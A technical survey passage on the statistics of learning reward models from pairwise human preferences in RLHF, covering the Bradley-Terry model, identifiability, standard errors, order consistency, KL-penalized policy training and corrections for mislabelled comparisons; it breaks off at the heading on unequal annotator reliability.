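# Statistical questions in learning reward models from human preference data

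## How comparisons become a reward model

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a numerical estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of language models fit this function to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces its modern form to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of play to train agents on Atari games. OpenAI made it famous in 2022 with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

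People who compare the same two responses do not always pick the same one. The usual fit treats their disagreement as random error around a single shared reward. That may be wrong, because only some of the differences between annotators are errors. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that annotators may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

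### Collecting the comparisons

Each row of a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. The annotator picks the polite response.

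Another comparison, which Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, is about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is worth checking for recent news, and the person chose GPT-4's answer. They may have preferred it for the correct name, the caution or the fuller sentence, but the label does not record which.

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. But a choice is only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response may still be wrong, as long as the annotator liked the alternative less. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties.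 However, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before fitting, which discards what the annotator reported about the strength of the preference.

Developers of the best-known models hire most of their annotators through data vendors. According to Lambert, a typical contract lasts about six weeks, and a smaller one costs about $500,000. The developer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions beforehand, so a label reflects those instructions as well as the annotator's taste. Users also supply comparisons. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, excerpted by the blogger ziyunli, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day.

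### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator chooses response y₁ over response y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

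where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a large gap means a near-certain choice.

Suppose the two rewards are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first response about 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1, so the prediction doesn't change. Comparisons therefore provide information only about differences in reward, not about its absolute level.

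Fitting runs the same calculation backwards. Given n comparisons, with yᵢ⁺ the chosen response and yᵢ⁻ the rejected one, the developer looks for the reward function that maximizes the average log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

If 100 annotators compare one pair and 73 choose the first response, the log-likelihood is 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d), where d is the difference in reward. It peaks at d = log(73/27), or about 0.99. If all 100 had chosen the first response, the log-likelihood would keep rising as d grew, and there would be no finite best value. In this model, the size of the estimated reward gap therefore depends on how many annotators disagree with the majority. Anyone who misunderstands why those 27 people chose the second response will also misinterpret the size of the gap.

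Real preference datasets contain far fewer than 100 choices per pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response.

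A reward model treats the reward as a function of features of the text, so a choice about one pair also informs the scores of similar responses. In the simplest version, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of several thousand numbers that a language model computes from the prompt x and response y, and η is a list of weights. Fitting η is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature lists. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the whole network to increase the log-likelihood. Lambert recommends a single pass through the data, since more passes tend to overfit.

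The log-likelihood above has no term for who made each choice. Many datasets record this, so the person fitting the model is choosing to leave it out. PRISM, for example, includes demographic details for its 1,500 participants in 75 countries.

### Random utility

One justification for the logistic curve comes from discrete choice models, which psychologists used to study judgements about stimuli and economists used to study choices such as how to travel to work. In a random utility model, a person assigns each option a fixed utility plus a random term and chooses the option with the larger sum. If the random terms are ε₁ and ε₂, the person chooses y₁ when r(x, y₁) + ε₁ > r(x, y₂) + ε₂, or equivalently when ε₂ < ε₁ + d, where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

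Now let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Hold ε₁ fixed at t. The probability that ε₂ falls below t + d is then exp(−e^(−(t+d))). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of t, weighting by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). With the substitution u = e^(−t), the average becomes

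P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) du = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the difference between the random terms follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the same argument gives Φ(d), the cumulative Gaussian curve, which is the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. For a single pair, the logistic and Gaussian models give similar probabilities. When the two distributions have the same spread, a reward difference that gives a probability of 0.73 under the logistic curve gives about 0.71 under the Gaussian one. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic form to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

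The source of the random term matters more. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator is perfectly consistent, always giving the same answer about a given pair, and the randomness comes from drawing a person from the population. They add that one can derive the same formula by treating each comparison as random instead, so that the same person might answer differently on another occasion.

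Both versions require the random terms to be independent across comparisons. This is a strong assumption if the terms stand for people's tastes, because someone who always favours short answers will differ from the average in the same direction across prompts.

### From reward to policy

The fitted reward model then replaces the annotators in judging responses. The language model, now called the policy and written π, responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy. Many of the policy's responses may be unlike any that the annotators saw.

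For that reason developers do not simply maximize the reward. They maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over prompts and the policy's own responses, and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's responses and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The number τ sets how much that movement costs. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text it already produced, where it has less room to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

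The exact solution to this objective is a policy π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Suppose the two responses from before, with rewards 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible ones, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. With τ = 1, the trained policy gives the higher-reward response with probability 0.73, the same proportion in which annotators chose it. With τ = 0.1, that probability is above 0.9999, so under a weak penalty the model almost never gives the response that 27 in 100 annotators chose.

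Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward as τ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood lets developers fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Where human comparisons remain in use

Human comparisons were central to training language models in 2022, but by 2026 they are one of several sources of feedback. For mathematics and code, developers often use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a program against a test. For open-ended tasks, many use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model uses to grade the response. Language models also choose between pairs of responses in place of people,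 which is known as AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI comparison less than a cent.

Human comparisons are still used mostly where there is no answer to check. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a test of correctness does not cover tone, helpfulness or safety. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, checking the final answer does not settle whether to reward style or length as well.

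The leading companies still collect human comparisons. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Google (2026) lists human preference data in a summary of Gemini's training data, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google also lets customers tune Gemini on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels. According to Lambert, it is not public how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI.

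Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. The rule is useful for someone buying data, but it treats disagreement between people as noise, which assumes that there is one right answer.

### Estimand, identification and estimation

Any attempt to learn from these data raises the same three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

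The estimand is the quantity that the procedure is meant to recover. For the pair on which annotators split 73 to 27, it might be the average utility of each response across a population, the share of people who prefer the first response, or the utility of each response to one particular user. Liu and colleagues consider choosing the estimand, rather than fitting a richer model, to be the central statistical challenge when annotators differ.

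An estimand is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. For a single pair, that distribution is described by one number, the preference probability of 0.73. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this number determines the difference between the two rewards but not each reward separately, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

The precision of the estimate does depend on the sample size. With 100 independent comparisons, the estimated difference of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.23, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.02. But a narrow interval is not evidence that the estimand was the right one. If the 27 dissenters have different values from the 73, there is no shared reward, even though the larger sample gives a very precise figure for one.

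Researchers hold four main views of what such a split means:

- **Random error.** Everyone shares one reward, and each annotator has some chance of choosing against it on any given occasion.
- **Unequal reliability.** Everyone shares one reward, but some annotators follow it more closely than others, because of expertise, care or the kind of prompt.
- **Different preferences.** The 27 really do prefer the other response and would choose it again tomorrow.
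- **No stable preference.** Many annotators had no settled opinion before someone asked, and their choices depend on framing and context or drift during the work, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues is common in RLHF.

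## The case for one shared reward with random error

Some disagreement between annotators is plainly error. An annotator who prefers "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa" when the question is who South Africa's current president is has made a mistake, and would probably choose differently after checking. If most disagreement is like this, it makes sense to assume that everyone shares one reward, treat each choice as a noisy measurement of it, and collect enough choices for the noise to average out.

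The assumption also greatly reduces the number of quantities to estimate. Among 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability. The Bradley-Terry model replaces these probabilities with 99 differences in reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give a reason for preferring this simplification to others. If only each response's average win rate is known, many tables of pairwise probabilities fit those averages. The Bradley-Terry table has the highest total entropy of these, meaning that it adds the least structure beyond the averages. The Gaussian distribution likewise has the highest entropy among distributions with a given mean and variance. This makes the model a reasonable default, though it is not evidence that people choose this way.

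The drawback is that the model rules out cycles, such as people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the log-odds add up, and the model predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time. The log-odds around any loop must therefore sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that the converse also holds, so if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, some Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the probabilities exactly. In principle this condition can be used to test the model, but the test needs data in which the same responses appear in several comparisons, and most preference datasets contain no loops.

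Passing the test would not show that the reward matches what people value on reflection. If all annotators share a habit of favouring concise answers, the loops still sum to zero. The fitted reward includes the habit because averaging only removes errors that are equally likely in either direction.

### What the comparisons determine

Under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons would determine the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. The rewards themselves would be determined only up to a constant for each prompt. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every response to the question about the late assignment and subtract 3 from the reward of every response to the question about South Africa without changing the likelihood.

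Adding c(x) to the reward does not affect policy training, because it multiplies the weight of every response to prompt x by exp(c(x)/τ), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. For example, the reward model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same response about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person. This constant has no effect on GRPO, a training algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt. The reward model also gave a response a bonus for matching the demographic group in its own prompt, which does affect training because the bonus differs between responses to the same prompt.

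The constant does matter when a developer ranks responses to different prompts together, for example to pick the best 30% of a dataset for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on six reward models, using helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and selection by the models' raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33. When they subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

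So the raw scores contained useful information about differences between prompts, even though three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences. This is probably because one function scores all prompts. A network that learns from comparisons to score correct answers above wrong ones will also tend to give higher scores on a prompt where all the answers are correct than on one where they are all wrong. But the likelihood doesn't guarantee this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small model to also match each prompt's average rating, it selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. *WildReward* (2026) similarly fits the reward to satisfaction levels on a single scale for all prompts, so that one threshold can filter out unacceptable responses.

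With a linear reward η·φ(x, y), comparisons also leave some of the weights undetermined. Liu and colleagues point out that the data can identify only the directions of η that change the difference in reward between compared responses. If both responses in every pair are in English, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on language. The same problem arises if the longer response always has more bullet points, in fixed proportion to the extra length. The comparisons then determine the combined effect of length and bullet points, but not how much is due to each. If a policy later writes short answers full of bullet points, their reward will depend on how the fitting procedure happened to divide the effect between the two features.

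The scale of the reward comes from an assumption about noise. If the random terms in people's judgements have scale b, people choose the first response with probability σ((u₁ − u₂)/b), where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities. The same 73% preference then implies a utility difference of 0.99 when b = 1 and 1.99 when b = 2. Sun and colleagues absorb b into the utilities, so they measure reward in units of noise.

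This is harmless if b is the same for every comparison. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving τ, and developers choose τ. But if people pay less attention to some prompts than to others, the same utility difference will produce different reward differences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that, without further restrictions, different combinations of reward, attention and default habits can produce the same observed choices.

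### Why reward models need features

The Bradley-Terry model originally gave each competitor its own score, an approach that works well for ranking chatbots. Sun and colleagues note that ranking N competitors from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Ignoring constants, that is about 630 comparisons for Chatbot Arena, which had far more.

Reward modelling, by contrast, uses very few comparisons per response. According to Fang and colleagues, HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses. For 320,000 responses, N log N is about four million, or 25 times the number of comparisons in the dataset.

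More fundamentally, separate scores would have no finite estimates. In 1957 Lester Ford proved that finite and unique estimates exist only if, for every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. When two responses are compared once, and neither is compared with anything else, the loser has no wins. The estimated reward difference d is therefore infinite, as it is after a unanimous vote. HH-RLHF would yield 160,000 infinite differences, with nothing linking one pair to another.

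A statistician can get a finite estimate by adding a prior distribution. With a standard Gaussian prior on d, a single win gives an estimate of about 0.40. But that number depends mostly on the prior, and a wider prior would give a larger estimate from the same choice.

Features solve the problem by letting different pairs inform the same weights. With a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

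P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(η·Δ), where Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).

This logistic regression has no intercept, because any constant in the reward cancels.

Suppose there are 100 different pairs, each compared once, and in each pair the two responses differ by one unit of politeness and in no other feature. If annotators choose the politer response 73 times, the log-likelihood is 73 log σ(η) + 27 log σ(−η). This is the same formula as for 100 comparisons of a single pair, so the estimate is again 0.99, and the weight is as precise as if 100 people had judged the same two responses. This assumes that politeness is worth the same amount in all 100 pairs. If it matters in emails to professors but not in questions about presidents, 0.99 is a kind of average across the pairs.

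Fang and colleagues describe this as a change from estimating scores on a connected graph of comparisons to learning a function from disconnected comparisons. It also lets the model score responses that nobody has compared, as policy training requires.

### Standard errors

One advantage of the standard model is that statisticians know how to calculate the uncertainty in its estimates. A comparison with preference probability p contributes p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the reward difference. At p = 0.73 that is 0.197, so 100 independent comparisons contribute 19.7. The standard error is one over the square root of the total, or 0.225. The resulting 95% interval for the reward difference, 0.55 to 1.44, corresponds to preference probabilities between 63% and 81%.

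The same calculation works for a list of weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the Fisher information for linear Bradley-Terry regression as

I = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Δᵢ Δᵢᵀ,

where Δᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i and pᵢ its preference probability. As the number of comparisons grows, the distribution of the estimated weights approaches a Gaussian centred on the true weights, with covariance I⁻¹. This property is called asymptotic normality, and it is what justifies the usual confidence intervals. The formula also shows why close comparisons are useful, since p(1 − p) is largest at one half, a fact that developers can use when choosing which pairs to label.

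The result holds only if the comparisons are independent, the reward is linear in the features, and the link function is right. The compared pairs must also differ in every direction of the feature space. Otherwise the matrix I has no inverse, and the standard error in the missing direction is infinite.

When each competitor has a separate score, the condition on features becomes a requirement that the comparison graph, in which a line joins any two competitors that have met, be connected. If no one has compared anything in one group with anything in another, the data contain no information about the gap between the groups. For random graphs in which the number of competitors n grows along with the data, Fang and colleagues report asymptotic normality when any given pair meets with probability at least of order (log n)^k/n for some power k. For less regular graphs, the number of matches per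 competitor generally has to stay reasonably balanced too, because competitors with few matches slow the convergence of the rest.

These results justify the error bars on a chatbot leaderboard better than those on a reward model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the widely used open models LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. HH-RLHF's 160,000 comparisons provide about 39 per feature weight, which may be enough if the features are fixed. But developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during fitting and the formula no longer applies directly. Fang and colleagues describe methods for confidence intervals and tests as largely undeveloped, even for models that give each competitor its own score plus a linear effect of features.

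### How fast a flexible reward model converges

Sun and colleagues prove a result that does not require a linear reward. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of d fixed features and that a neural network estimates it from n comparisons. The smoothness, β, is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the preference probabilities come close to 0 or 1. The network must be large enough and sparse enough, and the fitting procedure must come close to the best possible fit.

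Under these conditions, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks to zero. Apart from constants, the network's depth and a factor of log² n, the bound on the error is proportional to n^(−e), with exponent

e = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d).

The error here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, capped to keep it finite. Sun and colleagues then show that reward differences also converge over most of the feature space. This is a theoretical gain because it shows that a dataset in which each response appears once can, in the limit, determine the reward up to a constant.

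However, the rate is very slow when there are many features. With β = 2, 4,096 features and α = 1, the most favourable value, the exponent e is 4/4,100, or about 0.001. Halving n^(−e) would take 2^1,025 times as many comparisons, a number with 309 digits. A million comparisons reduce n^(−e) from 1 to only 0.987, while the factor of log² n grows to about 190. For the exponent to reach one half, the reward would need a smoothness of β = 2,048.

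With ten features instead of 4,096, the exponent would be 0.29, and halving n^(−e) would take about 11 times as much data. Real rewards may well depend mainly on a few directions in the feature space, and the bound is only an upper limit on the error, so actual reward models can learn much faster than it guarantees. The theorem shows that the method is consistent, but it does not explain this faster learning or help a developer decide how many comparisons to buy.

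The error in the reward can also be much larger than the error in the probability, because converting a probability p into a reward multiplies the error by roughly 1/(p(1 − p)). This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 when p is 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that it is better to compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in the later paper *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, find faster learning when people clearly prefer the best response to each alternative. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result, though it looks like the opposite, because the two results measure different things. Sun and colleagues bound the error in the size of reward differences, which is hard to estimate when almost everyone agrees. Luo and colleagues bound the loss from picking the response with the highest estimated reward,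 and a large gap makes it easier to pick the right one.

In Luo and colleagues' bound, assuming very clear preferences triples the exponent compared with assuming nothing about clarity. The exponent still depends on the number of features in much the same way. With β = 2 and 4,096 features, it is below 0.0005 even in the best case.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model does not need to get the sizes of rewards right, as long as a response with a higher true reward always gets a higher estimated reward. They call this property order consistency. Someone who generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will make the same choice whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 11.

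This allows a weaker assumption than the logistic curve, namely that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference in true reward is larger. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases, so a mistake about the exact shape of the link function need not make the order of rewards wrong.

Their formal guarantee covers fewer cases than their argument does. It applies when the reward model disagrees with fewer than 15% of annotators' labels on average across the population. In the running example, where annotators split 73 to 27, any fixed ordering disagrees with at least 27% of the labels, so the guarantee would not cover a dataset of such pairs.

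*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that does cover them. It assumes that the response with the higher true reward wins more than half the time, and that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. With unlimited data, minimizing any of a broad class of classification losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, then recovers the correct order.

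If only the order of responses matters, a simpler method may be enough. Sun and colleagues label every chosen response as a win and every rejected response as a loss, then train an ordinary classifier to predict wins from a single response. They use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. This method works with standard software such as LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

Sun and colleagues compared this approach with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 runs. The prompts came from the Helpful and Harmless datasets, and the responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning. An existing reward model stood in for the true reward, and simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in true reward and β now measures the annotator's ability. They then used each fitted reward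 model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and recorded how much the true reward improved.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less as Sun and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. At a fixed level of noise, the classifiers did better at every number of comparisons tested, from 5,000 to 40,000.

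The classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods behave with limited and noisy data, because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and no other model could describe their choices more accurately. The simulated annotators also all had the same reward, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether real annotators share one.

Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which improved the results across the datasets and models. One model's responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes them easy to label wrongly. If rewards within a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly when βs = 1 and 78% when βs = 2. Mixing prompts makes the typical difference in reward larger.

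The gain was greatest when both responses to a prompt came from the middle of a ranking of ten, and small when they were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly chosen pairs were closer to the middle-ranked case. Comparisons across prompts would also determine the per-prompt constants, which comparisons within a prompt cannot. However, the simulated annotators had a true score for every response to every prompt, whereas a person would first have to decide what it means for a polite email to be better than a correct answer about South Africa.

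### Training with a penalty

Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on how the rewards rank them, so it is a favourable test for order consistency. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because full reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation for 12,000 set-ups. Most RLHF uses the penalized objective, whose solution depends on exp(r/τ), so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

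Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and τ = 1. The distorted reward in the table ranks the responses in the same order as the true reward but gives A and B almost equal values.

| Response | True reward | Probability after training on true reward | Distorted reward | Probability after training on distorted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
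| A | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |

The average true reward is 1.58 after training on the true reward and 1.42 after training on the distorted one. Changing τ cannot turn one policy into the other, since it multiplies all the gaps by the same factor.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a more general example, in which a policy is trained to maximize the expected reward of the best of k responses instead of a single response. The optimal policy is the same as for ordinary penalized training on a particular increasing function of the reward. Transforming the reward in a way that preserves its order can therefore be equivalent to changing the training objective.

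Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward puts every pair of responses in the right order, the optimal policy under the penalty still has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This requires only that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good. It holds because exp(r/τ) multiplies the probabilities of better responses by larger factors than those of worse ones. In the example, both trained policies beat the reference policy, whose average true reward is 1. But the improvement may be tiny, and no reward model fitted to a finite dataset gets every pair right.

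The Bradley-Terry model has an advantage over the classifiers here, because its reward differences are log-odds of preference. If the two earlier responses that split annotators 73 to 27 are compared only with each other, a classifier learns win rates of 73% and 27%. The log-odds of these rates are 0.99 and −0.99, a difference of 1.99, which is twice the Bradley-Terry difference. With τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy would give the majority's choice a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.73. Doubling τ would correct this case, but the distortion is not a simple doubling when responses are compared with a wider range of alternatives.

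The sizes of rewards also affect the speed of training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps towards higher reward. They proved that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum time for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller means at least ten times as long. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also showed that training with a reward model that orders every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

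Razin and colleagues ran experiments on language models with up to eight billion parameters, and they normalized the rewards so that differences in overall scale did not drive the results. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Their result is about how long training takes, while Nishimori and colleagues' is about the policy at the end, so the two are compatible. Developers stop training long before the exact optimum, so a reward model that ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores may be of little use to them.

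Some training methods use only the order of the rewards. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its objective depends on the reward only through each response's rank among the reference policy's responses, so any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the objective unchanged. The argument for order consistency therefore applies fully to this method.

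## The case for a better model of annotator error

Even if annotators share a reward, the Bradley-Terry model may not describe their errors well. It assumes that all annotators are equally accurate, that almost nobody gets an easy question wrong, and that the probability of choosing one response over another is exactly a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Statisticians have relaxed each of these assumptions while keeping a single reward.

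### Mistaken labels

An annotator can click the wrong button even when one response is obviously better. A simple model adds such slips after the Bradley-Terry choice. Let d be the difference in reward between y₁ and y₂, let p = σ(d) be the probability that the annotator prefers y₁, and suppose that every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed. The label favours y₁ if the annotator preferred y₁ and did not slip, or preferred y₂ and did. The probability of this is

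q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Suppose e = 0.1 and the true difference is 2. Then p is 0.881 and q is 0.805, so a standard fit that ignores slips converges to log(0.805/0.195), or about 1.4. A true difference of 5 gives p = 0.993 and q = 0.895, and the fit converges to only about 2.1. The estimate cannot exceed log 9, or about 2.2, however large the true difference is.

Slips therefore compress large differences much more than small ones. The rewards stay in the right order as long as e is below one half, so picking the best of many responses would still work with unlimited data. But penalized training also depends on the sizes of the differences, which changing τ cannot restore.

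An annotator can choose the response with the lower reward without making a slip in this sense, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows such choices. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model favoured the response with the lower reward, although the simulation included no slips. Someone who counted those labels as mistakes and set e to 0.336 would correct for the same randomness twice.

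If e is known, a developer can correct the loss. Let ℓ₊ = −log σ(d) be the usual loss for a label that favours y₁, and ℓ₋ = −log σ(−d) the loss for the opposite label. For a label that favours y₁, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e)ℓ₊ − eℓ₋] / (1 − 2e),

and for the opposite label ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ change places. Suppose the annotator really preferred y₁. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and with probability e it is reversed, so the ℓ₋ terms cancel on average and leave [(1 − e)² − e²]ℓ₊/(1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, this is just ℓ₊, the loss without slips. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this kind of correction to DPO. With e = 0.1, the correction treats a split of 73 to 27 as one of 78.75 to 21.25, and the estimated difference rises from 0.99 to 1.31.

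The correction makes the estimate noisier, since the weights on ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are 1.125 and −0.125 when e = 0.1 but 3 and −2 when e = 0.4. When each pair has only one label, the negative weight also lets a network that can fit every label lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every difference, whereas the usual loss never falls below zero. Fitting q directly by maximum likelihood avoids this unbounded loss but also requires a value for e.

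The labels for a single pair cannot determine the error rate e. A split of 73 to 27 fits equally well with e = 0 and a reward difference of 0.99, or with e = 0.2 and a difference of 2.02. At e = 0.27, every dissenting label is an error and the difference is infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation. For this pair, those rates give differences from 1.13 to 2.02.

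Many pairs with shared features can reveal the slip rate e. As the predicted difference in reward grows, the share of labels that contradict the prediction should level off at e instead of falling to zero. This works only if the dataset contains very clear comparisons. The logistic curve must also be otherwise right, because some other curves approach certainty slowly even without slips. Even if both conditions hold, a reward r with slip rate e predicts the same labels as the reward −r with slip rate 1 − e, so the developer must assume that e is below one half.

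The slip rate also has to be estimated from comparisons that the reward model was not trained on. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits the reward to four fifths of the comparisons, freezes it, and estimates the slip rate and the overall scale of the reward on the remaining fifth. Using the training comparisons instead gives too low a slip rate, presumably because the reward model has learned to reproduce some of the slips.

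Slips may be more common in one direction than the other, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different rate for each. Suppose annotators accidentally click the first response 15% of the time when they prefer the second, and make the opposite slip 5% of the time. If they are equally likely to prefer either response, the first will win 55% of the labels. Unlike equal rates, unequal rates can therefore change which response appears better. Showing the responses in random order balances out this bias.

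*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) goes further and uses a neural network to estimate a slip rate that depends on the prompt and both responses. This is more realistic, because long or technical answers are easier to misread. But if the slip rate could take any value for every pair, it could explain any disagreement, and the reward differences would no longer be identifiable. Such a method's estimates therefore depend on how it limits variation in the slip rate.

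In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the methods that assumed some labels were wrong gave less accurate estimates when all the labels were right. The paper compared several methods, choosing the slip rate or an equivalent setting for each from a short list of values.

### Unequal reliability

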